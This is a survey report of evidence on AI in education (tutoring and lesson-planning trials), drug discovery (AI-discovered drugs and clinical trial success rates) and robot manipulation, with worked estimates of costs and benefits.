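In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested an AI tutor for much longer, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, one or two of the three grades were randomly assigned to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave hints instead of answers. The other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

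Pupils in the selected grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year on the district's regular maths test. Almost all of the gain came in the second year, when they practised more. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of participation in the second year. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes that pupils who had caught up and left the sessions no longer benefited.

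The AI tutor may have contributed very little. Nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages such as "idk". The gain per hour of practice was also about the same as other researchers had estimated for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

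The problem, Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, is that most students don't use the AI as they would a good tutor. Making it easier to reach did not obviously help, since students used it no more after Khan Academy set the chat window to open by itself in January 2026.

### Opposite results at universities

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. In autumn 2025, 15 of the instructors were randomly assigned to add an AI assistant to their course pages. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on the instructor's own materials to answer questions. The other 15 instructors taught the same or similar courses without it.

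Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this estimate is less certain. Students' recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

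However, the assistant itself can hardly have caused a loss of this size. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and that about 40% of those users had only one session. If the whole effect came through the users, each would have had to lose about 2 to 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student into the bottom 3% of the class. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also found losses among students who never opened the tool. Perhaps instructors ran their courses differently once they had the assistant. With 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in how strictly they marked could also have affected final grades.

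Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. The rest left it in the default mode, which gives the answer. The trial is therefore weak evidence about tutoring, though it suggests that adding a chatbot to a course page doesn't improve learning by itself.

A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result from a study of 7,200 students in 55 classes. The researchers gave instructors technical help to build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their students, including practice exams, coaches that ask questions, and role-play with simulated clients. They randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term. They then compared scores on exams taken without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision,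 with scores from earlier years.

In the trial, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. Students' satisfaction with the courses and their participation did not increase. The instructors had agreed to join a study about designing AI tools, so the average lecturer might achieve smaller gains. The trial was too small to show which of the many tools worked.

### Better practice, worse exams in Turkey

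A student can do better work with AI while learning less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania showed this in a trial with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Some pupils practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. On a later exam, which everyone took without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. Those who had received hints scored about the same as pupils who had practised without AI.

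*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a course on mathematical proofs. Students who got an AI helper early scored 2.6 points higher on homework than those who got it later. On the midterm, which they took without AI, they scored 2.5 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Trials that measure only homework or practice will therefore tend to overstate how much AI helps students learn.

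### What could explain the differences

| Trial | Students and length | How they used AI | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils, 8 weeks | in pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | ordinary lessons | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | 18 schools, 2 years | when they chose, in remedial sessions | usual remedial work, often with software | +0.06 to 0.08 a year |
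| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 students, one semester | when they chose | the same or similar courses | −0.37 (grades) |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | 7,200 students, three semesters | in ways their instructor designed | classes that started a term later | +0.32 |
| Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | nearly 1,000 pupils, practice sessions | as a source of answers | practice without AI | exam marks 17% lower |

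The trials differ in country, age and subject, so any explanation of their results is partly a guess. Withholding answers seems to prevent harm but is not enough to produce learning. Khanmigo also withheld answers, and most pupils didn't ask it questions.

Time on task probably matters more. Pupils in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini over eight weeks, while the Tennessee pupils practised for about half an hour a week and spent little of that talking to the tutor. In two other American districts, pupils were expected to use an AI tutor for two half-hour sessions a week, but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes an experiment that used AI to choose problems of the right difficulty. Students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on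 a handwritten exam, almost entirely because they spent more time and made more attempts.

Teachers can supply that time by making the tutor part of the lesson. The effect of the AI is then hard to separate from that of a well-planned lesson, and in Sierra Leone the classes with Gemini received both. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes that human oversight makes pupils use AI tutors more but has not raised their achievement. Tailoring the tool to the course seems to help pupils complete more of it. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, randomly assigned 2,440 secondary pupils to different chatbots. One tailored to the curriculum raised the share of course modules that pupils completed by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it by 5.0.

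The comparison group also affects how much an AI tutor appears to help. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, so a tutor can add more there than in a Tennessee school where the other pupils also use practice software. The fairest test of the AI itself gives every pupil the same software and only some of them the tutor. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test with more than 6,000 middle school pupils in the same Tennessee county. They concluded that AI can add something to ordinary practice software, depending on what happens after a pupil makes a mistake. On a later test, the most encouraging results came from pupils who had AI help and had to get several answers in a row right before moving on, but even these gains were only marginally significant.

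### Can AI teach the same for less?

The strongest case for saving money with software is in one-to-one tutoring. Good human tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 standard deviations but often cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Khan Academy programme at about $15. At $3,000 per pupil, human tutoring would cost about $1,000 for each 0.1 standard deviations gained, compared with about $25 for the software at the lower estimate of its effect.

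That makes the software far cheaper per unit of learning, but it still can't replace a human tutor. A pupil who needs to catch up by 0.3 this year cannot fit five years of software use into that time. To provide the same teaching for less money, an AI tutor would have to raise learning as much as a human tutor does in the same period.

There is some evidence that AI tutors can raise learning in short sessions. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), from Google and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, in which pupils who chatted with Google's model did at least as well as those who chatted with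 human tutors. But a human tutor checked every message the model wrote, so the trial still needed paid tutors, though one tutor might be able to look after more pupils this way.

Both trials tested tutoring that was already under way, so they did not test whether pupils would turn up and keep talking, which was the problem in Tennessee. A human tutor who expects a pupil at a set time partly solves that problem, and an AI tutor would need someone to do this.

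Most schools could not save much by replacing tutors with AI because, like the clinics without human scribes, they never had any to replace. For these schools, a cheap AI tutor is a way to teach more.

### Teachers' time

Teachers' pay is the much larger expense, and AI can save some of their time. The best-known trial, *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (National Foundation for Educational Research, 2024), randomly assigned 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools to plan lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds either with ChatGPT and a short guide or without any generative AI. Those with ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week on planning, 31% less than the 82 minutes the others spent. A panel that did not know which group had produced which materials found no difference in quality.

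The saving of about 25 minutes is less than 1% of a 45-hour week. It came from only one subject in two year groups, so a teacher who used ChatGPT for every class might save more. As with time saved on marking, the school's salary bill stays the same, so pupils gain only if the teacher spends the time on something that helps them. The English trial did not measure what pupils learned.

Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports another trial, which involved 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu and colleagues gave some of the teachers an AI assistant for ten weeks, and they mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their pupils found lessons less interesting and enjoyable. Scores on outside exams did not change on average, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting weaker results before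 the trial. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's text as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged, but he did not observe the lessons. Teachers who were not given the assistant could still use other AI tools, which would tend to hide any larger effect.

If AI saves a teacher half an hour and pupils learn just as much, the school is at least no worse off, but pupils lose out if the lessons become duller.

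### From test scores to earnings

Companies and researchers often translate learning gains into months of schooling, but the conversions vary so widely that adult earnings are a better measure. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the organisation that commissioned a study of an AI tutor in Arizona equated 0.11 standard deviations with three extra months. AEI equates 0.15 with six to nine months. A month of schooling therefore equals about 0.04 standard deviations by the first conversion and about half that by the second.

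Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), linked school and tax records for more than a million American children. They found that pupils who had a better teacher for one year, by one standard deviation of teacher quality, earned about 1.3% more at age 28. Such a teacher raises test scores by about 0.13 standard deviations. Dividing one number by the other gives a rule of thumb:

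rise in yearly earnings ≈ 10% × (test score gain in standard deviations)

A gain of 0.06, the lower estimate from Tennessee, would then raise a pupil's earnings by 0.6% a year. Chetty and colleagues valued the average American's lifetime earnings at about $522,000 at age 12, in 2010 dollars. This is less than people earn over a career because later income counts for less. The gain is therefore worth 0.6% of $522,000, or about $3,100 per pupil, against a cost of $15. A gain of 0.26 for an American pupil would be worth about $13,600. The same percentage increase in earnings would be worth far less in Sierra Leone, where wages are much lower.

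Suppose every American worker had once had a year of schooling with the 0.06 gain. Their earnings would be 0.6% higher, and because wages are about 60% of output, annual GDP would be about 0.36% higher. Cutting the cost of the country's schools by 5–10% would save a similar amount, 0.2–0.4% of GDP. The savings would come at once, but the learning gain would take about 50 years to arrive in full, as workers who had missed it retired.

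Eight years of AI tutoring would probably be worth less than the sum of the yearly gains, which is nearly 3% of GDP. In Tennessee, pupils in their second year of the programme gained less than pupils in their first, although that comparison covers a small, unrepresentative group.

These calculations all assume that the gain lasts. Chetty and colleagues found that about three quarters of a good teacher's effect on test scores disappears within a few years, yet the effect on earnings still shows up at age 28. The 10% rule therefore already allows for some fading. Applying it to AI tutors assumes that their gains last as well as those from a good teacher, who may also teach pupils to concentrate or to like the subject. No AI trial has followed pupils long enough to check. Oreopoulos and Low found no effect of the first year's programme on the next autumn's scores, but the first-year effect was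 too small for them to have detected whatever remained of it.

The rule also assumes that employers will pay as much for the same skills in future as they do now. If AI does most of the calculation at work, maths skills could be worth less, or worth more to people who have to check its results. If employers pay people partly for being more skilled than others, the gain to a pupil who improves alone overstates the gain per pupil when everyone improves.

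These doubts matter less for the cheapest programmes. If 99% of the Tennessee gain disappeared, the remaining 1% would be worth about $31, still twice the price of the software. It is harder to tell whether the AI added anything to the practice exercises, which a school could have bought without it.

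## Whether AI shortens the path from a molecule to an approved drug

A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach patients, and more than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach them. The case that research stands to gain most from AI depends on AI shortening that time or reducing those failures. So far, AI seems to have shortened the first few years of the process. It may also be producing safer molecules, but there is very little evidence yet that it finds treatments that are more likely to work.

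### The stages and where AI acts

A company that wants a drug for a lung disease first chooses a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease, and then designs a molecule that changes what the protein does. It tests the molecule in cells and animals, then in people in three phases. Finally, it applies for approval from a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

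| Stage | What it tests | Typical length | Share that move on | Main use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | which protein to act on, and with what | 2.5–4 years | – | searching biological data, designing and ranking molecules |
| Animal tests | whether the drug is safe enough to try in people | the rest of the 3–6 years before phase I | – | predicting how the molecule will behave |
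| Phase I | safety and dose, in 20–100 people | several months | 52% | little so far |
| Phase II | signs of effect, in up to several hundred patients | up to 2 years | 29% | choosing the disease or group of patients |
| Phase III | proof of effect, in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 58% | finding patients |
| Approval | the regulator checks the evidence | 6 months or more | 91% | helping to prepare and check documents |

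The phase sizes and lengths are FDA figures listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and the success rates are industry averages for 2011 to 2020. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives the 2.5–4 years for finding a candidate, and *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives the 3–6 years from target to phase I.

The three phases add up to roughly two to seven years, but BIO, the American biotech trade association, puts the average time from phase I to approval at 10.5 years. Companies spend much of the difference planning the next trial, looking for patients and waiting for the regulator.

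The best-known estimate of the cost of developing an approved drug is about $2.6 billion, including the cost of failures, from a 2014 Tufts University study. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company based in Hong Kong, estimates that a traditional programme costs over $400 million before human trials and says its own cost about a tenth as much. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of $671 million for the three phases of human trials, including failures. These figures don't add up to $2.6 billion because they cover different drugs and account differently for the cost of having money tied up during development.

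AI has had its clearest effect before human trials. Insilico took 12–18 months to find each of 22 drug candidates, according to BioSpace, so it saved one to three years on each. That is at most a fifth of the total of about 15 years it takes to develop a drug.

### Which success rate matters most

Multiplying the four success rates gives the chance that a drug entering phase I will reach the market:

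0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 8%

This matches the 7.9% that BIO reported. The success rate has since fallen to 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which draws on nearly 11,000 drug programmes. The FDA's rounded rates imply a similar overall rate, but with more of the failures in phase III.

Early studies suggested that AI might raise the success rate to about 85% in phase I and 40% in phase II. The table shows the effect of each change and the number of trials companies would have to start for each drug that reaches the market.

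| Scenario | Chance of approval | Phase I trials per approved drug | Phase II trials | Phase III trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 8% | 12.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Phase I success of 85% | 13% | 7.7 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Phase II success of 40% | 11% | 9.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Both | 18% | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 |

The improvement in phase I success, from 52% to 85%, raises the chance of approval more than the improvement in phase II, from 29% to 40%. But it reduces only the number of phase I trials needed, and those are the smallest and cheapest. With invented costs of $5 million for a phase I trial, $20 million for a phase II trial and $100 million for a phase III trial, the better phase I rate would cut the cost of trials per approved drug by 6%, and the better phase II rate by 14%. The calculation leaves out the cost of finding each candidate, which AI may also reduce.

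Phase II has the most room to improve. If every drug passed it, about 27% would reach the market, compared with about 15% if every drug passed phase I.

The phase II success rate is harder to raise than the phase I rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether it is safe and how long it stays in the body. Phase II tests the idea that acting on this target will help people with this disease. An AI model can learn to predict a molecule's properties from the many thousands of molecules that chemists have already measured. Very few targets have been properly tested in patients, so there is much less data to learn from.

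Two drugs developed with AI failed in trials. BenevolentAI used AI to choose a target for eczema and tested a cream on 91 adults for 28 days. The cream was safe but did not reduce itch or inflammation enough. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In an early trial, a marker of nerve damage in the patients' blood rose when it should have fallen.

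### What the counts show

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Boston Consulting Group, made the first careful count of AI-discovered drugs in human trials. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI biotech companies and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with phase I results, 21 had passed, and of the 10 with phase II results, 4 had passed, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

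The phase I result is probably better than chance, but the phase II result may not be. Even if AI drugs were no better than average, at least 4 out of 10 would pass about a third of the time. Researchers would need results from about 140 drugs to reliably tell a true rate of 40% from one of 29%.

A count presented at the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting found that 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials by December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Of these, 60 had completed phase I and only 8 had completed phase II. Jayatunga and colleagues had counted ten that completed phase II two years earlier, so the two counts must use different rules. Another tracker counts over 173 AI-designed drugs in trials.

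The health data company IQVIA has made the most useful comparison so far, between AI programmes at small drug companies and other programmes at companies of the same kind and size (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed phase I, a substantially higher share than in the other group. In phase II, the two groups did about equally well.

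An average success rate in phase II is encouraging, because if AI had only helped weak drugs get through phase I, more of them would have failed in phase II. If 75% of drugs passed phase I and success rates in later phases stayed average, a drug's chance of approval would be about 11%, compared with 8% now. But IQVIA's sample is small, and success rates across the industry have not changed.

Part of the advantage may come from choosing easier problems. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programmes use well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Some AI drugs have still been dangerous, including a cancer drug that the software company Schrödinger stopped developing in 2025 after it caused two deaths in phase I. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*,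 Bilodeau (2026) warns that the advantage might not last into later trials.

Even if AI drugs do well, there are few of them so far. Of 117 entering phase I, about 9 would reach the market at average success rates and about 21 at the 18% rate in the table. By comparison, 79 new drugs reached patients worldwide in 2025. The counts of AI drugs understate AI's reach because they leave out much of the AI that large drug companies use in their own laboratories.

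### Rentosertib, the strongest single case

Rentosertib, a pill from Insilico, is the leading example of a drug developed with AI from the first idea to a result in patients. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design the molecule. The two steps took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers followed.

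The next trial, a small, early phase II study, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that 17 patients received the placebo and 54 the drug. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. According to Insilico Medicine, that volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

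Only 18 patients received that dose, and their average gain could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 186 millilitres. Drug Discovery and Development reports that seven patients in the trial stopped treatment because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking an existing drug for the disease. Of the 18 patients on that dose, 12 (67%) finished the course, compared with 88% of the placebo group. The result is encouraging for a target that nobody had linked to fibrosis before, but a trial this small can't establish that the drug works.

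Insilico gave the drug to the first phase III patient in September 2026. The trial will compare it with a placebo over a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. Finding the drug with AI took a year and a half, but testing it in people, which began in 2022, will take at least seven.

### What counts as "AI-discovered"

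No regulator defines "AI-discovered", and companies use the label whether AI chose the target, designed the molecule, predicted its side effects or suggested which patients to treat. Jayatunga and colleagues also included old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. In IQVIA's group, the largest share of programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful, including rentosertib, did both.

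The "AI drug" label matters most for zasocitinib, which could be the first drug with that label to reach the market. It is a daily pill for psoriasis, a skin disease, and blocks an immune protein called TYK2. In two phase III trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. Zasocitinib also beat apremilast, an older pill, according to Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026). The Japanese company Takeda has applied for approval, and the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

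Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, used simulations of molecular physics and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, objects to calling zasocitinib the first approved AI drug because the company found the compound in 2020, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

The target was not new either, since Bristol Myers Squibb had launched Sotyktu, which blocks the same protein, in 2022. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu. Approval would therefore be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

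Isomorphic Labs is at the other extreme, with strong AI and no drug in trials. In February 2026 it reported that its design software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how a drug molecule fits into a protein. Hassabis first expected trials to begin by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026, but in mid-November 2026 the company reported only "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immune diseases.

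### Proteins that bind

AI is also designing proteins, the class of drugs that includes antibodies. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do this by reasoning and writing code, while specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs bound their targets, and the company found evidence of binding for all five targets it tried.

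If every target were equally easy, an 11% success rate would give a laboratory that tested 20 designs about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. A small team could then find a starting point for a protein drug in weeks.

But binding is only the first requirement. A protein can stick to its target without changing what the target does, or it can also stick to other proteins and cause side effects. The body may break it down within hours, or the immune system may attack it. And if the target has little to do with the disease, even a protein that binds perfectly will fail in phase II.

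GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from Generate:Biomedicines, shows how much else a protein drug needs. The company says it used AI to make the antibody bind tightly and stay in the body longer. In a phase I trial with 96 patients, half of the drug remained in the body after about 89 days, so one injection every six months may be enough. It is now in two phase III trials, each planned for 786 people.

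### Do trials set the pace whatever AI does?

People who doubt that AI will speed up medicine often say that human trials set the pace, however fast the earlier steps become. So far, this has been true for any single drug. According to Roland, developing new drugs took as long in 2025 as at any point in the past decade, because both the trials and the gaps between them got longer.

Finding patients takes up much of a trial's time, and AI could speed it up. Insilico expects 37 months between the first dose in its phase III trial and the main results, although each patient takes the drug for only 12. Most of the other 25 months will presumably go on recruitment, even though each of the 47 centres needs to find only about seven patients. Generate's asthma trials started around the beginning of 2026 and should finish recruiting in the first half of 2028, with results less than a year later.

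IQVIA has called recruitment the largest opportunity to shorten trials. Software could search hospital records for patients who fit the criteria and alert their doctors. If Insilico found patients twice as fast, it might have its results about a year sooner. The number of patients with a given disease would still limit recruitment, and if AI sends many more drugs into trials, those trials will compete for the same people.

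The work between trials looks even more suitable for AI because company staff do it at a computer. They analyse data, write plans for the next trial and prepare documents for regulators. No study has yet shown that AI shortens the gaps between trials, and these gaps were still growing in 2025.

Zasocitinib is a test of Amodei's argument that trials are slow mainly because today's drugs barely work. Its effect is so large that about ten patients per group would be enough to show it beats a placebo. But Takeda collected results from nearly 3,000 patients, partly to compare it with other drugs and partly to look for rare side effects. Still, the FDA's decision will come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound, much faster than average. So a very effective drug can get through trials faster, but not within a year.

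Regulatory review leaves less time to save. The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026 for priority review, which will take about six months, so even an instant decision would save only that much. The agency has published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer to improve its own work, but neither change reduces the patient evidence a new drug needs. Regulators could save more time by accepting earlier signs of benefit, such as 12 weeks of lung measurements instead of a year, but they would then approve more drugs that turn out not to work.

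The claim about trials is weaker for the number of new drugs. If AI raised success rates to 85% in phase I and 40% in phase II, 100 drugs entering trials would produce 18 approvals instead of 8, even if every trial took as long as before. Patients would wait about a decade for the first of the extra drugs, then get more than twice as many new drugs each year. But the 100 drugs would also need 34 phase III trials instead of 15, so phase III, which has the largest and slowest trials, would need more than twice as many patients, doctors and hospitals.

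## Whether robots can do manual work outside fixed settings

Much of health care, most building work and housework, and additional drug trials need people on site. If robots could do this work in ordinary places, physical work might be where AI brings the largest gain. At the end of 2026, robots can navigate many places they share with people, but they handle objects reliably only in places arranged for them. Their handling is improving quickly.

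### Why welding a car is easier than clearing a table

Car factories have used robot arms since the 1960s. A typical arm welds the same joint on thousands of identical car frames. An engineer programs the movement once, and the arm can repeat it with almost no sensing because the factory brings every frame to the same spot at the same angle.

Nobody can program a robot in advance to clear a table, because no two tables look alike after dinner. The robot has to find the glass behind the bottle and grip it firmly enough to lift it without breaking it. A crumpled napkin has no fixed shape, so knowing where one corner is doesn't help much in locating the rest. If the robot knocks over the bottle, it has to notice, stand the bottle up and wipe away the wine, none of which was part of the original job. A welding arm, by contrast, can stop and wait for a technician when something goes wrong.

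Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, an Epoch AI report, rated how well the best robots of February 2026 could do 14 tasks without human control:

| Stage reached | Tasks that mostly need hands | Tasks that mostly need getting about |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | underwater inspection |
| Pilots in real settings | – | delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
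| Works in the laboratory | sorting parcels, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | – |
| Works in the laboratory with severe limits | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish | – |
| Only fragments demonstrated | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | – |

All three tasks that mostly involve moving around had left the laboratory, compared with one of the eleven that involve handling objects. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but a robot reaching for a glass can't. A robot crossing a room is also meant to avoid contact, so its designers don't have to control how hard it presses.

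The one exception among the handling tasks, stowing goods in warehouses, depends on a fixed setting. Amazon's Vulcan arm stows items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, but it stays in one place, in an area closed to people, and requests help when it gets stuck.

### How a robot learns a task

Most robots that handle varied objects now run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements. The robot makes a short movement, takes new images, and repeats this until the cup is in the sink.

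Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet. It can recognise a cup and associate dirty cups with sinks before it has moved anything. Google DeepMind and two American robotics companies, Physical Intelligence and Figure, start this way. The robot maker 1X instead starts with a model that generates video, and Skild AI starts with huge numbers of simulations.

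Next, people record demonstrations by teleoperation, controlling the robot from a distance as it does the task hundreds of times. The recordings pair the camera images from each moment with the movement the person made next, and training adjusts the model until it predicts those movements well.

Robots trained to copy skilled operators get few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because the operators rarely make them. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre off the usual path while reaching for a cup, the camera image differs slightly from those in the training recordings, and the next movement is a little worse. These small errors can add up until the hand misses the cup.

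Practice helps robots cope with varied conditions, and it costs least in simulation. A simulated robot can try a task millions of times without breaking anything, while developers vary the lighting, the friction and the weight of the objects. This works well for walking but less well for handling wet towels or sticky pans, whose behaviour is hard to simulate accurately.

A robot can also practise on the job, trying the task alone while a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. These corrections cover the situations in which the robot fails, so they are more useful for training than another perfect demonstration. Robots in paid work can supply such data as a by-product. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months.

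Training a robot on many tasks first seems to work better than training it only on the task it will do. The Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, and the broadly trained model did as well as or better than the single-task models on nearly every task. It still needed extra training on each task.

Some developers divide the work between two models. In Google DeepMind's system, a reasoning model plans the job and tracks its progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the arms. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) released a small version of the action model that can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data.

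### Are there enough data?

Some developers expect robots to improve as language models did, through more data and larger models. Generalist AI, which trains its models on recordings of real-world manipulation, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of this data and was adding 10,000 a week.

Physical Intelligence has some of the best evidence that robots can cope with new places if their training data is varied enough. It trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes and then had it tidy bedrooms in homes it had never seen. The model did almost as well as a version trained in the test homes. But the company reported the result itself, and the robot often failed on the first try.

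Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks physical data are too scarce for this approach to work soon. In the journal *Science Robotics* in 2025, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that large language models learn from. Generalist's 270,000 hours of data come to about 31 years. At 10,000 more hours a week, the company would need roughly 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

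The comparison is crude, because an hour of video and arm movements contains much more information than an hour of reading. A robot that starts from an internet-trained model also doesn't need to learn from scratch what a cup is. Still, developers behave as if data were scarce. Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid robot, opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin to record training data with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). Goldberg would rather use conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they can collect data while they work.

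Another objection is that robots are learning from the wrong kind of data. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, argued in 2025 that humanoids would not become dexterous by learning from video, because human hands rely on touch, which video doesn't record.

An informal challenge called the Robot Olympics has since tested part of this claim. The roboticist who devised it chose tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter partly because he thought they would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible without touch (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*).

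A robot can do these tasks without touch, but it may not do them reliably. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average across the challenge. With the key, the robot was about five times slower than a person, and Rivière and Denain suspect it had learned those particular locks. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the few robots that handle varied objects reliably, does measure force. Touch may therefore matter most for raising the success rate from about half of attempts to nearly all.

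### Language models at the controls

Since September 2026, general-purpose language models have been controlling robots surprisingly well. A model typically writes a short program to move the robot, looks at the result and revises the program. This complicates the argument about data, because these models have learned mostly from text, images and code.

Brooks had also dismissed this idea. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he told Greengard in *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?*. Research at Anthropic on somewhat older models partly supported him. The models mostly failed when driving a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that could already move the robot.

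After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) judged the fifth version astonishingly good. OpenAI was demonstrating its own model, but systematic comparisons support the same conclusion.

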